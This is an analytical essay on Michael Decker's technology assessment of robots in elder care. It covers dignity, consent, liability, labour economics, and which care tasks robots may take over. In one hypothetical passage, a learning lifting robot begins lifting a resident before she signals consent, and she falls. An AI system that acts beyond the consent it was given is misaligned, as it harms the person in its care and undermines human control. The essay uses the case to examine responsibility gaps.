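# Michael Decker on care robots and the ethics of robots in elder care

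## Who is Michael Decker, and how does he assess a technology?

Michael Decker is a German physicist who works in technology assessment (TA), which studies the intended and unintended consequences of a technology to advise those who make decisions about it. Since the late 1990s he has asked which human actions robots may take over, repeatedly using elder care as an example. The robots used in such care vary widely and include PARO, a Japanese robot seal meant to comfort people, and Care-O-bot, a mobile assistant from Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes. Decker studies the consequences of using these machines, and has done much of this work with engineers, lawyers, economists, psychologists and philosophers.

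Decker studied physics at Heidelberg and received his doctorate there in 1995. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the German Aerospace Centre before moving into technology assessment, first at the Europäische Akademie, a research institute in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler. He qualified as a professor in the subject at Freiburg. He became a full professor at Karlsruhe in 2009, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) profile *Prof. Dr. Michael Decker*. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), he headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) and, from 2015, a division with 110 professors and about 1,200 staff.

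On 1 June 2025 he became director general of the Deutsches Museum, the museum of science and technology in Munich, and a professor at TUM. In KIT's *Michael Decker New General Director of the Deutsche Museum* (2025), he links the museum job to his previous one, saying that discussing the good and bad consequences of technologies, besides showing them, "was exactly what I was doing at KIT". TUM lists two of his papers on service robots among his key publications and calls the topic "more relevant today than ever".

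### What technology assessment does

Technology assessment started as a service to a parliament. In his lecture slides *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, Decker (2022) traces it to the US Congress, which founded an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Congress wanted to supervise the government better, kept receiving contradictory studies, and lacked information relevant to its decisions. Several European parliaments later set up similar offices, and ITAS runs the one that advises the German Bundestag. This origin explains why Decker means his analyses to end in recommendations that a ministry or a parliament could act on, a habit that can puzzle philosophers.

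A new technology usually makes winners and losers, and the assessor has to find out who they are. *Robots, artificial intelligence and humans* (2023), from Germany's academy of engineering, acatech, reports an example Decker gave in a talk in November 2023. When a town in southern Germany enlarges its railway station, commuters get to work faster, as planned, but the people next door get building noise and lose green space. A lifting robot in a nursing home raises the same sort of problem. It may spare the nurse's back, strain the operator's budget and leave the resident feeling handled by a machine. No single discipline is competent to judge all of these effects, so Decker insists on bringing several together.

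The ethics behind the recommendations also has two parts. In a note to his 2008 article on caregiving robots, Decker says technology assessment combines deontological ethics, which derives what people should do from general principles, with teleological ethics, which looks at the consequences and usefulness of an action. He takes this combination from the philosophers Carl Friedrich Gethmann and Georg Kamp. The two kinds of ethics can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a robot washes patients at half the cost and with fewer injuries to staff, but the patients never agreed to it. The consequences may well favour using the robot, even though doing so would violate a principle against treating patients as objects. Decker's note does not rank the two kinds of ethics, so his conclusions depend a good deal on which principle he applies and how firmly he holds to it.

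### Why the definition of a service robot matters

In *Robotik*, Christaller, Decker, Gilsbach and colleagues (2001) defined robots as sensorimotor machines that extend the human ability to act, with more degrees of freedom and a wider range of behaviour than other machines. An automatic garage door has sensors and a motor but is too simple to qualify. Decker, Dillmann and colleagues (2011) noted in *Service robotics* that a modern car or aircraft would qualify. The hidden sensors and motors of a flat fitted out to assist an old person might qualify too.

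A service robot is a robot that performs services for people or institutions, partly or fully automatically, outside industrial manufacturing. The Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation has used a definition of this kind since 1994, and the International Federation of Robotics has a similar one that it calls preliminary. Both definitions work partly by excluding industrial manufacturing, so they cover a very mixed class of robots. Of the 77,000 service robots sold worldwide for commercial use by the end of 2010, 30 per cent went to defence, rescue and security and 25 per cent to agriculture. These sales included milking machines, so the total was not a sign that robots were ready for nursing.

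In the review essay *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen*, Decker (2022) reports that the service-robot market grew by 32 per cent in 2019, to 11.2 billion dollars. Medical robots, mostly for surgery, made up 47 per cent of the market and logistics about 43 per cent. But he argues that surgery and logistics are essentially production outside a factory, because people can arrange an operating theatre or a warehouse to suit the machine.

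Decker considers the setting in which a robot works more important than the sector. When manufacturers brought in industrial robots, they redesigned the whole production process around them. A factory hall is a closed space, a cage often keeps people away from the moving arm, and everyone who works there can be trained. A private flat is not laid out for a robot, and visitors do not expect to meet one. The user is a layperson, and an old person in need of care may be unable to instruct the robot properly or may believe it has abilities it lacks. The robot therefore has to do most of the adapting, by learning about its surroundings and its user. But a robot that learns may react in ways that no one can predict in detail, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for any damage it causes.

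The contrast is less clear in a nursing home, which is a home for residents and a workplace for staff. Decker regards hospitals and nursing homes as far from standardised. But his lecture slides *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern* (Decker, 2017) include a care trolley that drives itself to where a nurse needs it. Trained staff use it and it runs along corridors, so it has more in common with a warehouse robot than with a companion robot for someone with dementia who lives alone. Both are called care robots, but an assessment of one does not apply to the other.

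The word "autonomous", which appears in most definitions, needs similar treatment. Christaller and his co-authors distinguished three levels of autonomy, which Decker still used in 2017. Technical autonomy is complex automation, in which a machine steers and acts within a certain space of movement. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to adopt attitudes and act for reasons, in ways that are in principle unpredictable. Ideal autonomy is moral self-determination in Kant's sense. Robots have only technical autonomy, and Decker argues that nobody should want to give them more, because a robot with interests of its own would eventually refuse to serve and would no longer be a means to anyone's end.

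### The framework of 2011

Decker describes the method most fully in the 2011 paper, which he wrote with six Karlsruhe colleagues: Rüdiger Dillmann, Thomas Dreier, Martin Fischer, Mathias Gutmann, Ingrid Ott and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann. The paper is a plan for a study, with results promised for January 2013, and consists mostly of questions.

Decker and colleagues chose three cases and ordered them by how far the people involved can learn to handle the robot. In the first, farming, a farmer can train the staff who work with a milking robot and make them sit an exam, though cows cannot be fully described in technical terms and a cyclist may cross a field where a driverless tractor is working. Training is more limited in the second case, road traffic. Drivers need a licence and insurance, but nearly everyone is supposed to be able to drive, and pedestrians have not agreed to anything.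 Driver assistance is attractive because ignoring the right of way, unsuitable speed and following too closely together account for about 40 per cent of the accidents with injuries in the German figures the group cites.

The group placed toys, kitchen helpers and care robots at the far end of the scale, in private life. One example is ARMAR, a humanoid robot from Karlsruhe that can fetch a drink from the fridge or load a dishwasher, and learns by watching a person demonstrate. Children and sick people may not be able to read a manual or keep to a maintenance schedule, so designers look for controls that need no instruction. Some conclude that the robot should look human, because people already know how to deal with one another. The psychological side of the framework includes a warning about the "uncanny valley", where a machine that looks almost human can strike people as eerie, which defeats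 the purpose of making it look human.

Each discipline then asks its own questions about the cases. Engineers need a checklist of what counts as success. For vacuuming the list is short: a clean floor, undamaged furniture, tolerable noise and a reasonable running time. Economists point out that a service is consumed as it is produced and that customers can judge its quality only once they use it. This leaves little room for standardisation, yet robots depend on standardised procedures. Economists also ask whether the people who pay for a robot are the ones who benefit from it, and how many jobs it creates compared with the number it replaces.

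The lawyers face a dilemma over liability. If the rules are too strict, no one will make or use service robots, but if they are too lax, faulty machines will turn the public against all of them. The lawyers ask whether ordinary product liability is enough or whether service robots need the absolute liability that applies to nuclear power. Psychologists look at how work is divided between humans and robots. If the robot's tasks are assigned first, the human may be left with whatever the robot cannot do, which is a poor way to design a job. Someone also has to decide when a robot may act without instructions or correct what it registers as a human mistake.

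The group's ethical analysis began with whether a technical solution is desirable for defensible reasons, using care as its example. KIT's description of the project, *Interdisciplinary technology assessment of service robots*, sets out the conflict. Robots might let people live independently for longer and might reduce costs, but old people also have basic needs, including freedom, autonomy and contact with others. Gutmann and the other authors wanted ethicists to go further and examine what it means to say that a machine supports, replaces or surpasses a human performance, and what picture of the human being engineers unknowingly build into their machines.

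To join these strands, the authors proposed "seed texts". Each specialist writes a text that is sound by the standards of their own discipline, the group discusses it, and the text changes until it helps support a joint recommendation. A later example of what they wanted comes from "Who is taking over?", a chapter Decker wrote alone for Funk and Irrgang's *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014). He points out that a patient's right to refuse a robot rests on an ethical argument, shapes the design of the controls, is supported by the law of responsibility and costs money.

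The framework has no rule for cases where experts from different disciplines reach opposite conclusions. Its authors call it "expert-based" and mention empirical studies of what carers and patients accept only as a possible extension. This is odd, because carers and patients are the people most affected. They have a much larger part in Decker's later research on dementia.

The paper distinguishes two roles a person can have in relation to a robot, and the distinction matters a great deal for elder care. Sometimes, the authors write, the user is a subject who acts by means of a robot and in cooperation with it. In other cases a person, such as a hospital patient, may become "a pure object" of the system. These roles do not correspond to levels of training. A surgeon who steers an operating robot is its user, while the patient it operates on may be a competent engineer. Care often involves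 both roles. Decker describes one arrangement in which an old person deals with the robot alone at home and another in which a professional carer or a relative also takes part. In the second, the carer can use the robot as a tool while the person in bed is its object.

### Which human actions may a robot replace?

The question behind the framework is whether robots can replace human beings, and Decker was writing about it before the framework existed. In 1997 the Europäische Akademie published a paper of his whose subtitle translates as "reflections on the replaceability of the human being", and a chapter he wrote in 2000 is titled "Replacing human beings by robots". In the 2001 book, Christaller and colleagues, a group of eight, took up the question. The book has chapters on robotics and human action, on law and on health economics, and ends with recommendations, one of which concerns patients'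 consent.

In his chapter for Funk and Irrgang, Decker uses "replaceability of the human being" to mean that a robot can take a person's place as the actor, but only in a particular context of action. The phrase is not a claim about what people are worth. He treats the robot as a means to an end. After the oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, for example, the end was to stop the leak, and an underwater robot cut off a torn pipe and lowered a dome over it. No human being could have worked at that depth without elaborate protection. Christaller and his co-authors had called such machines "expansion robots", because they extend human reach into places that are too distant, too small or too dangerous, and had recommended promoting them. Few people would object to that, but nursing is a harder case because it is work on human beings that other people already do.

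Decker divides the question by discipline into technical, economic, legal, ethical and psychological replaceability. In his 2022 slides, he illustrates the technical kind with a vacuuming robot and ARMAR, the legal kind with computer analysis of X-ray images and with Care-O-bot, and the ethical kind with PARO, Care-O-bot and Ri-Man, a robot from the Japanese research institute Riken. A task can pass one test and fail another. For example, Decker writes that algorithms already read some X-ray images better than doctors do, yet the responsible decision stays with the doctor. He still sees the burden of proof shifting, because a doctor who disagrees with the machine now has to explain why. This means replacement can happen gradually even if the formal division of labour doesn't change.

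Decker holds that a robot may take over those parts of a human service that it can perform while "keeping the meaning" of the service. People can easily agree on whether a floor is clean, but a checklist for care is harder to write, because a full description of the service would have to include friendliness and helpfulness as well. Decker leaves open how anyone could establish that a robot had delivered these, or whether it would take a long conversation between the person cared for and the provider to find out.

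## When does a care robot violate a person's dignity?

A robot can lift an old person out of bed without any technical fault and still leave them feeling like an object. Decker addressed this side of the replacement problem in *Caregiving robots and ethical reflection* (2008), an article in *AI & Society*, and took his standard from Immanuel Kant.

Decker starts from the view that a robot is a means to human ends and replaces all or part of a human action. Technology, economics, law and ethics all limit such replacements. Decker derives the ethical limit from Kant's formula of humanity, the principle that people must always treat themselves and one another also as ends and never merely as means. His test case is care of the old and infirm. When a robot replaces a nurse, the action is done to a person, who may have strong views about the replacement, whereas an underwater robot that replaces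 a diver cuts a pipe, which has no interests. Decker then turns to robots that learn, to which the principle is harder to apply.

In his note on Kant, Decker renders the rule as "always at the same time as an end and never as a means", omitting Kant's word "merely" (*bloß*) before "as a means". A resident uses the nurse to get a clean bed and the nurse uses the resident to earn a salary, but neither wrongs the other as long as each respects that the other has purposes too. Read literally, Decker's version would forbid nursing even without robots. The omission is probably a slip, since "at the same time as an end" makes sense only if people may also be treated as means.

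In one of Kant's examples, a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not agree to the plan. In care, the test is whether the person receiving it could share the purpose of what is done to her. She can share the purpose of getting to breakfast, but hardly that of saving money on night staff to her detriment.

Kant also contrasts dignity with price. People can exchange a thing that has a price for something of equal value, but a being with dignity has no equivalent. Decker's idea of replaceability does not conflict with this, because it applies to actions, and one nurse takes over another's actions at every change of shift. His argument mainly concerns the dignity of the person receiving care.

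### From the principle to rules

The practical rules predate the article. In 2001, Christaller and his co-authors made sixteen recommendations, one of them about robots in care. They had in mind computer-aided ventilators, devices for moving a patient to another bed, aids for regaining mobility, and assistants for old and disabled people at home. They held that only human beings should take responsibility for caring for other human beings, and that replacing someone's human carers with robots treats that person as an object. They therefore recommended using robots only as tools or technical assistants, including to help people stay independent in their own homes.

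Under a separate recommendation, people set the goals, and designers must respect the ban on instrumentalisation when they divide decisions between human and machine. A robot must be controllable, meaning that people can understand, predict and influence it. Where a robot can make its own decisions, someone must tell the people affected, and they must agree, expressly or tacitly. In medical treatment and care, a refusal should work as a veto. Decker showed the full text at a conference in Vienna in 2017 and again in Wuppertal in 2022, so he has stood by it for two decades.

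Decker's 2022 slides include the recommendation to promote "expansion robots", which extend human reach. He illustrated it with a picture of Ri-Man, a Japanese robot built to lift people, and put a question mark after the robot's name. The doubt is reasonable, because a lifting robot extends the strength of a nurse who stands beside it but can also make her unnecessary.

### A lift with a carer and without one

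Suppose a resident cannot get from her bed to her wheelchair on her own. A carer explains that a robot will lift her and waits for her to nod. During the lift, the carer talks to her and keeps a hand near the stop button. Decker's principle permits this because the resident shares the purpose of the lift and can change her mind halfway through. If she had refused and the carer had used the robot anyway, the lift would have violated the principle, however gentle it was.

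*Robotics for Good Care* (2020), an opinion by the German Ethics Council, also uses lifting as an example. The Council, an independent body that advises the German government and parliament, points out that a carer's touch can calm people and build trust, and that this may disappear when a machine does the lifting. But some residents are relieved when nobody has to hold them so closely, and a carer who is not straining her back can pay more attention to the person. The Council sees a danger of humiliation when a robot moves people without their consent or handles them impersonally.

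Now suppose the home buys more of these robots and takes the carers off the ward. The robot arrives at seven and makes the same movements as before. Under the 2001 recommendation this is no longer permissible, because robots have replaced the human carers. The resident can still refuse the robot, but nobody is there to help her up another way, so refusing means staying in bed. Her right to refuse means little unless she can use it and still receive care. Nobody will notice that her hip hurts today, or that she would rather sleep until eight. The home sets her morning timetable to suit its budget, and she has no say in it.

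But she might prefer a ward without human carers. The two recommendations would then conflict, because the veto right protects her wishes and the ban on removing carers applies regardless of them. There are still good reasons for the ban. She may have agreed only because the alternative was a two-hour wait, and her neighbours, who agreed to nothing, lose their carers too. Neither reason applies to someone who has a real choice and likes to be left alone with a machine, and the 2001 recommendations don't adequately address that case.

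The absence of a carer is also not enough to violate a person's dignity. An old man who lives alone and tells his own robot to help him out of a chair has something close to the independence that Christaller and colleagues wanted robots to support. Nobody has taken a carer away from him, and he controls the robot. In the terms of the 2011 framework, he acts by means of the robot, whereas the resident on the empty ward has become the robot's object.

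### When a person cannot refuse

Decker reports that critics have challenged the veto because it assumes the patient is mentally fit, which is often not the case in elder care. Decker put the number of people with dementia in Germany at about 1.2 million in 2017, roughly 7 per cent of those over 65.

Relying on tacit consent makes the difficulty worse. Tacit consent is enough when a healthy adult lets a vacuuming robot into the room. But when a care home resident no longer follows what is going on around her, a carer can infer almost nothing from her silence, and staff who are short of time have a strong incentive to treat it as consent.

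Where informed consent is impossible, the German Ethics Council wants relatives, nurses and doctors to work out the person's presumed wishes together. It also wants carers to keep checking whether the person is at ease with the technology. This improves on a veto alone, but it gives the decision to people with interests of their own. A daughter may care most about safety, and a nurse may badly need the robot's help.

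A person's behaviour can partly make up for the lack of formal consent. The Council reports a study in which people with advanced dementia watched a robot dog and talked to it or about it, but hesitated to touch it. They were expressing a preference, although they probably could not have given formal consent. If a resident stiffens whenever the lifting robot approaches, a carer can treat that as a refusal. Someone has to be there to see it, which is a further reason for keeping carers on the ward.

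### Institutions, staff and control

Strictly speaking, a robot cannot treat anyone merely as a means, because it has no ends of its own. The German Ethics Council holds that only persons can be moral agents, and it assigns responsibility to carers, the people they look after, care homes, manufacturers and health policymakers. Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) similarly argue that human beings have duties to respect dignity, while the only norms for robots concern how the machines ought to be. They also distinguish the demand for respect, which rests on a standing that nobody can lose, from whether and how people meet it. On this view, the resident on the empty ward keeps her full dignity, but the people who run the home have failed to respect it.

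The objection strengthens Decker's argument more than it weakens it, because the ban on removing carers was always a rule for the people who plan staffing. But the objection does mean that nobody can certify a robot as compatible with dignity by inspecting it.

A harder objection is that human carers treat people as objects too. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey retell a story from a British parliamentary report. A woman visited her husband in hospital and found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, since the staff would have changed the sheets. The Sharkeys cite the psychologist Tom Kitwood, who described objectification as treating a person like "a lump of dead matter", and they fear that carers who use lifting robots insensitively will make it worse. But they also argue that people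 could be spared such distress if they could summon a robot wheelchair themselves and tell it to take them to the toilet. They suggest that some people may even prefer a machine's help with washing and using the toilet.

For the Sharkeys, a lot depends on who controls the robot and whether its makers designed it to help the old person or to cut costs. That seems right, and it matches Decker's distinction between acting by means of a robot and being its object. Their wheelchair is only a possibility, but the story changes what we compare robots with. Most robots would do badly against a good nurse with plenty of time, though some would be better than waiting an hour and a half. But a home that caused the wait by cutting staff cannot use it to justify replacing the remaining staff.

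In *In the hands of machines?* (2006), the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow predicted that robots would reduce human contact. Even floor-cleaning robots worried them, because a chat with the cleaner may be a valuable part of an old person's day. Their prediction depends on what institutions do with the time they save, and a home that gave the time back to residents would prove it wrong. The German Ethics Council warns that a resident who can eat or dress with a robot's help may see less of the staff, because the home has given the staff other work. It recommends against financing robots by cutting other parts of care.

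Studies that Sharkey and Sharkey collected suggest that losing social contact might raise older people's risk of dementia. Among 823 older people in Chicago, whom researchers followed over five years, the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. In a study of 2,513 Japanese-American men, those whose social engagement declined between midlife and old age had a higher risk of dementia. These are correlations, and early dementia can make people withdraw. None of this evidence comes from homes that replaced carers with robots. Decker's Kantian argument does not depend on it, because on that argument removing the carers would be wrong even if everyone on the ward stayed healthy. The evidence does matter for the half of his method that weighs consequences.

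Sparrow and Sparrow propose deliberation with older people as the ethical test for robots in aged care. This would fix a weakness in the individual veto. A resident refuses the robot at the bedside, after the home has bought it and perhaps planned staff shifts around it. Deliberation could happen before the purchase, and residents could reject the staffing plan along with the robot.

### How far does autonomy go?

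Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, give an old person's wishes much more weight than Decker does. They rank the user's autonomy above both safety and social connectedness. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted Care-O-bot as a companion for frail people, especially those living alone. They argue from equal treatment. A middle-aged man may choose friends his family dislikes, even if his daughter cooks his meals and does his laundry. Stiff joints and a worse memory do not by themselves make an older man less able to decide how to live, so he too may make his own mistakes and take the consequences.

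On this view, a person who wants the robot and no carer should be allowed to choose that, provided she has the mental capacity to decide. Sorell and Draper limit their framework to people with that capacity, so it offers little help on a dementia ward. They also doubt that Care-O-bot is worth its cost, and think machine-assisted care is more likely to use a mixture of simpler devices, some of them not robots.

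Even defenders of autonomy accept that it has limits. Sharkey and Sharkey ask whether a robot should obey an old person who orders it to throw her off the balcony. Kant would have said no, because his formula of humanity also applies to how people treat themselves. The example shows that the formula of humanity and respect for choice are different principles, but it does not mean a care home may overrule every risky wish, such as a wish to walk in the rain.

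Decker's veto right is narrower than autonomy in Sorell and Draper's sense. It entitles a person to refuse a robot, but not to have one or to refuse the carer. The German Ethics Council goes further. It asks for equal access to robots that would clearly benefit people, and it accepts that some people want to live with technical help and as little human help as possible. Yet its overall position is close to that of Christaller and colleagues in 2001, whom it cites for the view that only persons should set goals. It avoids the term "nursing robot" because the term might suggest that the robot is a colleague equal to a human nurse.

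The Council also says that robots should complement nursing and never substitute for it, yet it asks for guidelines on which parts of care a technology may replace entirely. These positions are compatible if robots take over single actions while people remain responsible for the care as a whole. But a care home could hand over one action after another, each defensible on its own, until the carer had little left to do.

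### Who answers for a robot that learns?

Suppose the lifting robot learns from every lift. Over several weeks it registers that this resident always cooperates, and it begins to lift her before she has nodded. One morning she is not ready, and she falls. The home has serviced the robot as required, and the robot had no fault when it left the factory.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whose 2004 paper Decker cites in *Caregiving robots and ethical reflection*, called this kind of problem a responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they assume one of them can know and control what the machine does. When a machine changes its behaviour in use, neither may have enough control to be fairly blamed. The machine cannot be blamed either, which leaves nobody responsible.

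Christaller and colleagues had tried to divide liability within existing law. The maker would be liable for mistakes in construction, manufacture and instructions. The owner would be liable only for his own faults or those of people working for him, such as poor maintenance or bad organisation. Because an injured outsider cannot see into the machine, they reversed the burden of proof, so the owner has to show that he was not at fault. They also suggested insurance based on ordinary liability cover. This leaves the gap partly open, because an owner who can prove that he did everything right pays nothing, and after the early lift he might well be able to prove it.

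In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008) found few ethical regulations that dealt explicitly with robots, but a vast number that might apply to them. By 2020 the German Ethics Council wanted lawmakers to guarantee compensation, for example through absolute liability, which requires no fault and cannot be excluded by contract.

European law has since become more favourable to injured people. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Makers also cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose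 after delivery if it came from software under their control. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes one once the injured person shows that it is likely.

This closes much of the financial gap for the resident who fell. The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, and certain losses of property and data, but not humiliation alone. If the robot lifts her too early every morning without hurting her, she has no claim under the directive, though the home is plainly failing to respect her.

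Learning also undermines consent. Under the 2001 recommendation, someone must tell her where the robot makes its own decisions, but a robot that learns may behave differently months after she agreed to it. The home could explain the robot and ask for her consent again every few months, but restricting what the robot may learn is better. It might adjust its grip and speed to her body, while the rule that it waits for her sign stays fixed.

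## Which care tasks can go to robots, and which should stay with carers?

The rule that robots in care should remain tools leaves open how much of a carer's work a home may hand over to them. Decker, Fischer and Ott (2017), in *Service Robotics and Human Labor*, examined that question using economics and work science, the study of how people do their jobs and how to design them well. Martin Fischer, a specialist in vocational education, and Ingrid Ott, an economist, had both worked on the 2011 framework. The paper contains no data of its own and is meant to prepare for studies of particular robots.

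### The cheapest degree of automation

The economic part begins with a firm that can divide its work between people and machines in any proportion without changing the quality. As the degree of automation *x* rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the firm spends less on labour and more on robots. It chooses the *x* that minimises the sum of the two costs.

Decker and colleagues draw these cost curves without numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose robots do a share *x* of the work, labour costs 100(1 − *x*)² and robots cost 60*x*². The costs are squared because the firm automates the easy tasks first, so each further task costs more to automate. Total cost is lowest when moving a little more work to robots saves as much in wages as it adds in machinery. This happens when 200(1 − *x*) = 120*x*, or *x* = 62.5 per cent. The firm then pays 37.5, compared with 100 for people alone and 60 for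 robots alone.

If the firm pays its workers badly, so that labour costs only 40(1 − *x*)², the best degree of automation falls to 40 per cent. With the original wages and robots at half the price, it would rise to about 77 per cent. The paper applies this reasoning to care. As long as care work is poorly paid and foreign workers fill the vacancies, homes have little reason to replace staff with robots on a large scale. The paper doesn't mention the awkward consequence that a pay rise for carers would strengthen the business case for robots.

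This model cannot describe cooperation, because it treats people and robots as perfect substitutes and assigns every task to one or the other. Its scale cannot represent a carer steadying a resident while a robot lifts her, since 50 per cent automation would mean that the robot does half of the lifts alone. The model also leaves out the possibility that a robot could make an hour of the carer's work more productive.

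### Robots and three levels of skill

To allow for cooperation, the authors use a production function, a formula for how much output (*Y*) a set of inputs yields. The inputs are robots (*R*) and workers with high (*H*), medium (*M*) and low (*L*) skills:

Y = A · H^α · ( a · (b · R^θ + (1 − b) · L^θ)^(ρ/θ) + (1 − a) · M^ρ )^((1 − α)/ρ)

The innermost bracket combines robots and low-skilled workers, and *b* sets the weight of the robots. The outer bracket combines this bundle with medium-skilled workers, and *a* sets the weight of the bundle. α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to highly skilled workers. *A* is a general level of productivity that applies equally to all the inputs.

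The parameters θ and ρ, which can take any value up to 1, determine how easily firms can substitute one input for another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Between robots and low-skilled workers, it equals 1/(1 − θ). If θ is 0.5, the elasticity is 2, so the two are substitutes: when robots become 1 per cent cheaper relative to these workers, firms use about 2 per cent more robots per worker. If θ is −1, the elasticity is 0.5, and the same price cut raises the ratio by only about half a per cent. The two are then complements, because a robot is of little use without a worker beside it. At θ = 1, they are perfect substitutes, as in the cost model. The parameter ρ likewise determines how easily firms can substitute between medium-skilled workers and the bundle.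 Highly skilled workers always benefit in this function, since each extra robot raises what another hour of their work produces.

The authors estimate none of these parameters, so the function lets them describe possibilities but not make a forecast. It also fits poorly with their conclusion. The function groups robots with low-skilled workers, and their example is a robot that complements highly qualified staff while replacing less skilled ones. But they conclude that they expect pressure on people with a medium level of education, because low-skilled workers cost so little that modern service robots are unlikely to compete with them.

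Low wages can explain part of this, as in the cost model. The function can also fit the conclusion if θ is low and ρ is high, because a robot then makes a low-skilled assistant more productive, and together they replace someone with more training. The authors don't make this argument, but it would be the more worrying prediction for care, because a home would keep its cheapest staff and lose the nurses best able to tell when a resident is getting ill.

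Decker and colleagues also suggest that humans and machines are substitutes in the early phases of a technology and become complements as it advances. I see no reason for this in their model, since a better robot might equally take over the part of the task that the human had kept. Even if robots and carers do complement each other, carers' jobs are not guaranteed. Decker and colleagues say that staff who work more efficiently with robots might make half of the jobs in a service unnecessary.

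### What people and machines each do well

Comparing the cost of a robot and a human only works if both provide the same service. In manufacturing they often do, because nobody can tell from a finished car whether a person or a robot assembled it. In care, it depends on whether friendliness is part of the service, and Decker thinks it is. Someone who considers friendliness an extra will find many more care tasks that a robot can do.

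The paper therefore recommends comparing the strengths of humans and machines before dividing up a task. On this approach, engineers should build robots that complement users' skills, and usually shouldn't try to copy exactly what people already do. Robots do best at work that is partly standardised but still varies. If a task never varies, a simpler machine will do, such as a washing machine for laundry. If a task can't be standardised at all, as with looking after small children, a robot soon reaches its limits. Within that range, the paper favours giving robots work that is heavy, damages people's health or has to be done at night, and work that old, ill or disabled people can't manage themselves.

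They want decisions to stay with the staff, partly because of what they call the automation paradox. People who supervise an automated system have draining, monotonous work while it runs normally, but when it fails they suddenly have to make difficult decisions that they no longer know how to make. Suppose a monitoring system watches thirty beds at night and picks out the alarms that matter. For months the nurse only confirms its choices. Then it breaks down, two residents call at once, and she has to judge which of them is in danger. Formal authority over the final decision would not have prepared her for this, because approving a machine's suggestions gives her little practice in judging for herself. She would need to keep making some of these decisions unaided.

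The paper is cautious about using robots for care itself. There is no agreement that residents, relatives, carers and insurers would accept what a robot does as "care", even though German care services are already defined quite narrowly, as the provision of particular functions, which might seem to suit robots. Even with a labour shortage, and even if engineers solved every technical problem, the authors expect robots to be a "limited option", working alongside carers and among people untrained in using them.

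They reach the "possibly disillusioning conclusion" that no general assessment of service robots is possible. An assessor has to look at a particular robot in a particular service and ask what the clients expect and can afford, what skills and pay the staff have, whether the provider can run the service profitably, and what the robot costs to buy and maintain. These questions are sensible, but an assessor could answer them all and still not know what to do if a robot performs a task well and cheaply but something valuable is lost.

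### Is the task done for its result?

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) address that problem in *When Should We Use Care Robots?* by adapting an approach from the debate about performance-enhancing technologies in sport. They distinguish goal-directed activities, whose main point is a result outside the activity, such as arriving somewhere by car, from practice-oriented activities, whose point lies largely in doing them. Running a race is practice-oriented, so a runner who took a taxi to the finishing line would miss the point of it.

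Most care is both, so the two philosophers break activities into smaller parts. For example, nurses collect urine from children who are having chemotherapy so that a laboratory can test it for toxins. The nurse's contact with the child matters, but fetching the sample from the toilet adds nothing to that contact and exposes the nurse to toxins that can pass through the skin. The philosophers describe a hypothetical robot that does only the fetching. It travels to the room, waits for the nurse to confirm that she is there, collects the sample and brings it back to her. She decides whether the robot takes it to the laboratory or analyses it itself, and she remains responsible for passing on the result.

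Work science also supports giving this task to a robot, because the task harms staff. The philosophers add that the nurse should be at the door to keep her connection with the child, as well as to supervise the machine.

### Lifting, feeding and conversation

From the standpoint of work science, lifting looks ideal for a robot because it strains carers' backs and much of the movement can be standardised. Someone who works with the resident should still decide whether and when to lift. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe find the case harder. Lifting moves the resident from a bed to a wheelchair, but it also builds trust, as the German Ethics Council noted, and lets the carer check the resident's physical state. A home cannot separate transport from building trust as easily as it can with the urine sample, because the trust develops during the lift.

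They conclude that both descriptions of lifting are legitimate and that the old person should generally choose between them. If she regards it as transport, she may reasonably prefer a machine. They accept that a nursing home cannot grant every preference, and they warn that economic pressure could make human help unavailable to those who want it. Their position deals better than the 2017 paper with the resident who likes being alone with a robot, but it still requires the home to employ enough carers for her neighbours.

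Neither paper analyses feeding in detail. Feeding is light work, but a carer has to notice whether someone is tired, has had enough or is having trouble swallowing, so a robot that feeds a passive resident does badly by the standards of work science. A device that helps a man with shaking hands bring the spoon to his own mouth does much better, because it gives him an ability he lacks. The nature-of-activities approach separates moving the spoon, which is done for nutrition, from the meal, which people value partly for the company. A care home could therefore let a robot move the spoon while a carer sits with the resident.

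*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites research reviews with similar findings. Feeding robots have allowed some patients to eat more independently and reduced carers' hands-on work. But nursing staff have stronger reservations about using robots for feeding, bathing and companionship than for indirect or physically demanding tasks.

Conversation is the clearest case of a task that should stay with people. Chatting with friends is one of the philosophers' standard examples of a practice, since its point isn't to exchange information efficiently. The 2017 paper reaches a similar conclusion with a weaker argument, that robots cannot deliver the emotional quality of a service or can only simulate it in an obvious way. Language models have since made the simulation much less obvious, which weakens that argument insofar as it relies on people being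 able to tell the difference. The philosophers' argument still holds, because a resident who wants her carer's company does not get it from a machine, however well the machine talks.

Some talk in a nursing home is still goal-directed. A robot can remind a resident to take a pill or tell her what is for lunch. But a lonely resident may ask about lunch because she wants someone to come in, and if a robot answers, she loses that visit.

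### What happened in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence on whether homes use robots to replace carers comes from Japan. Eggleston and colleagues analysed 857 nursing homes from a 2017 survey and found that 26 per cent had at least one robot. The most common were monitoring systems, which signal that someone has left her bed or fallen. About 15 per cent of the homes had these, while 8 per cent had robots for transferring people and 3 per cent had robots for communication.

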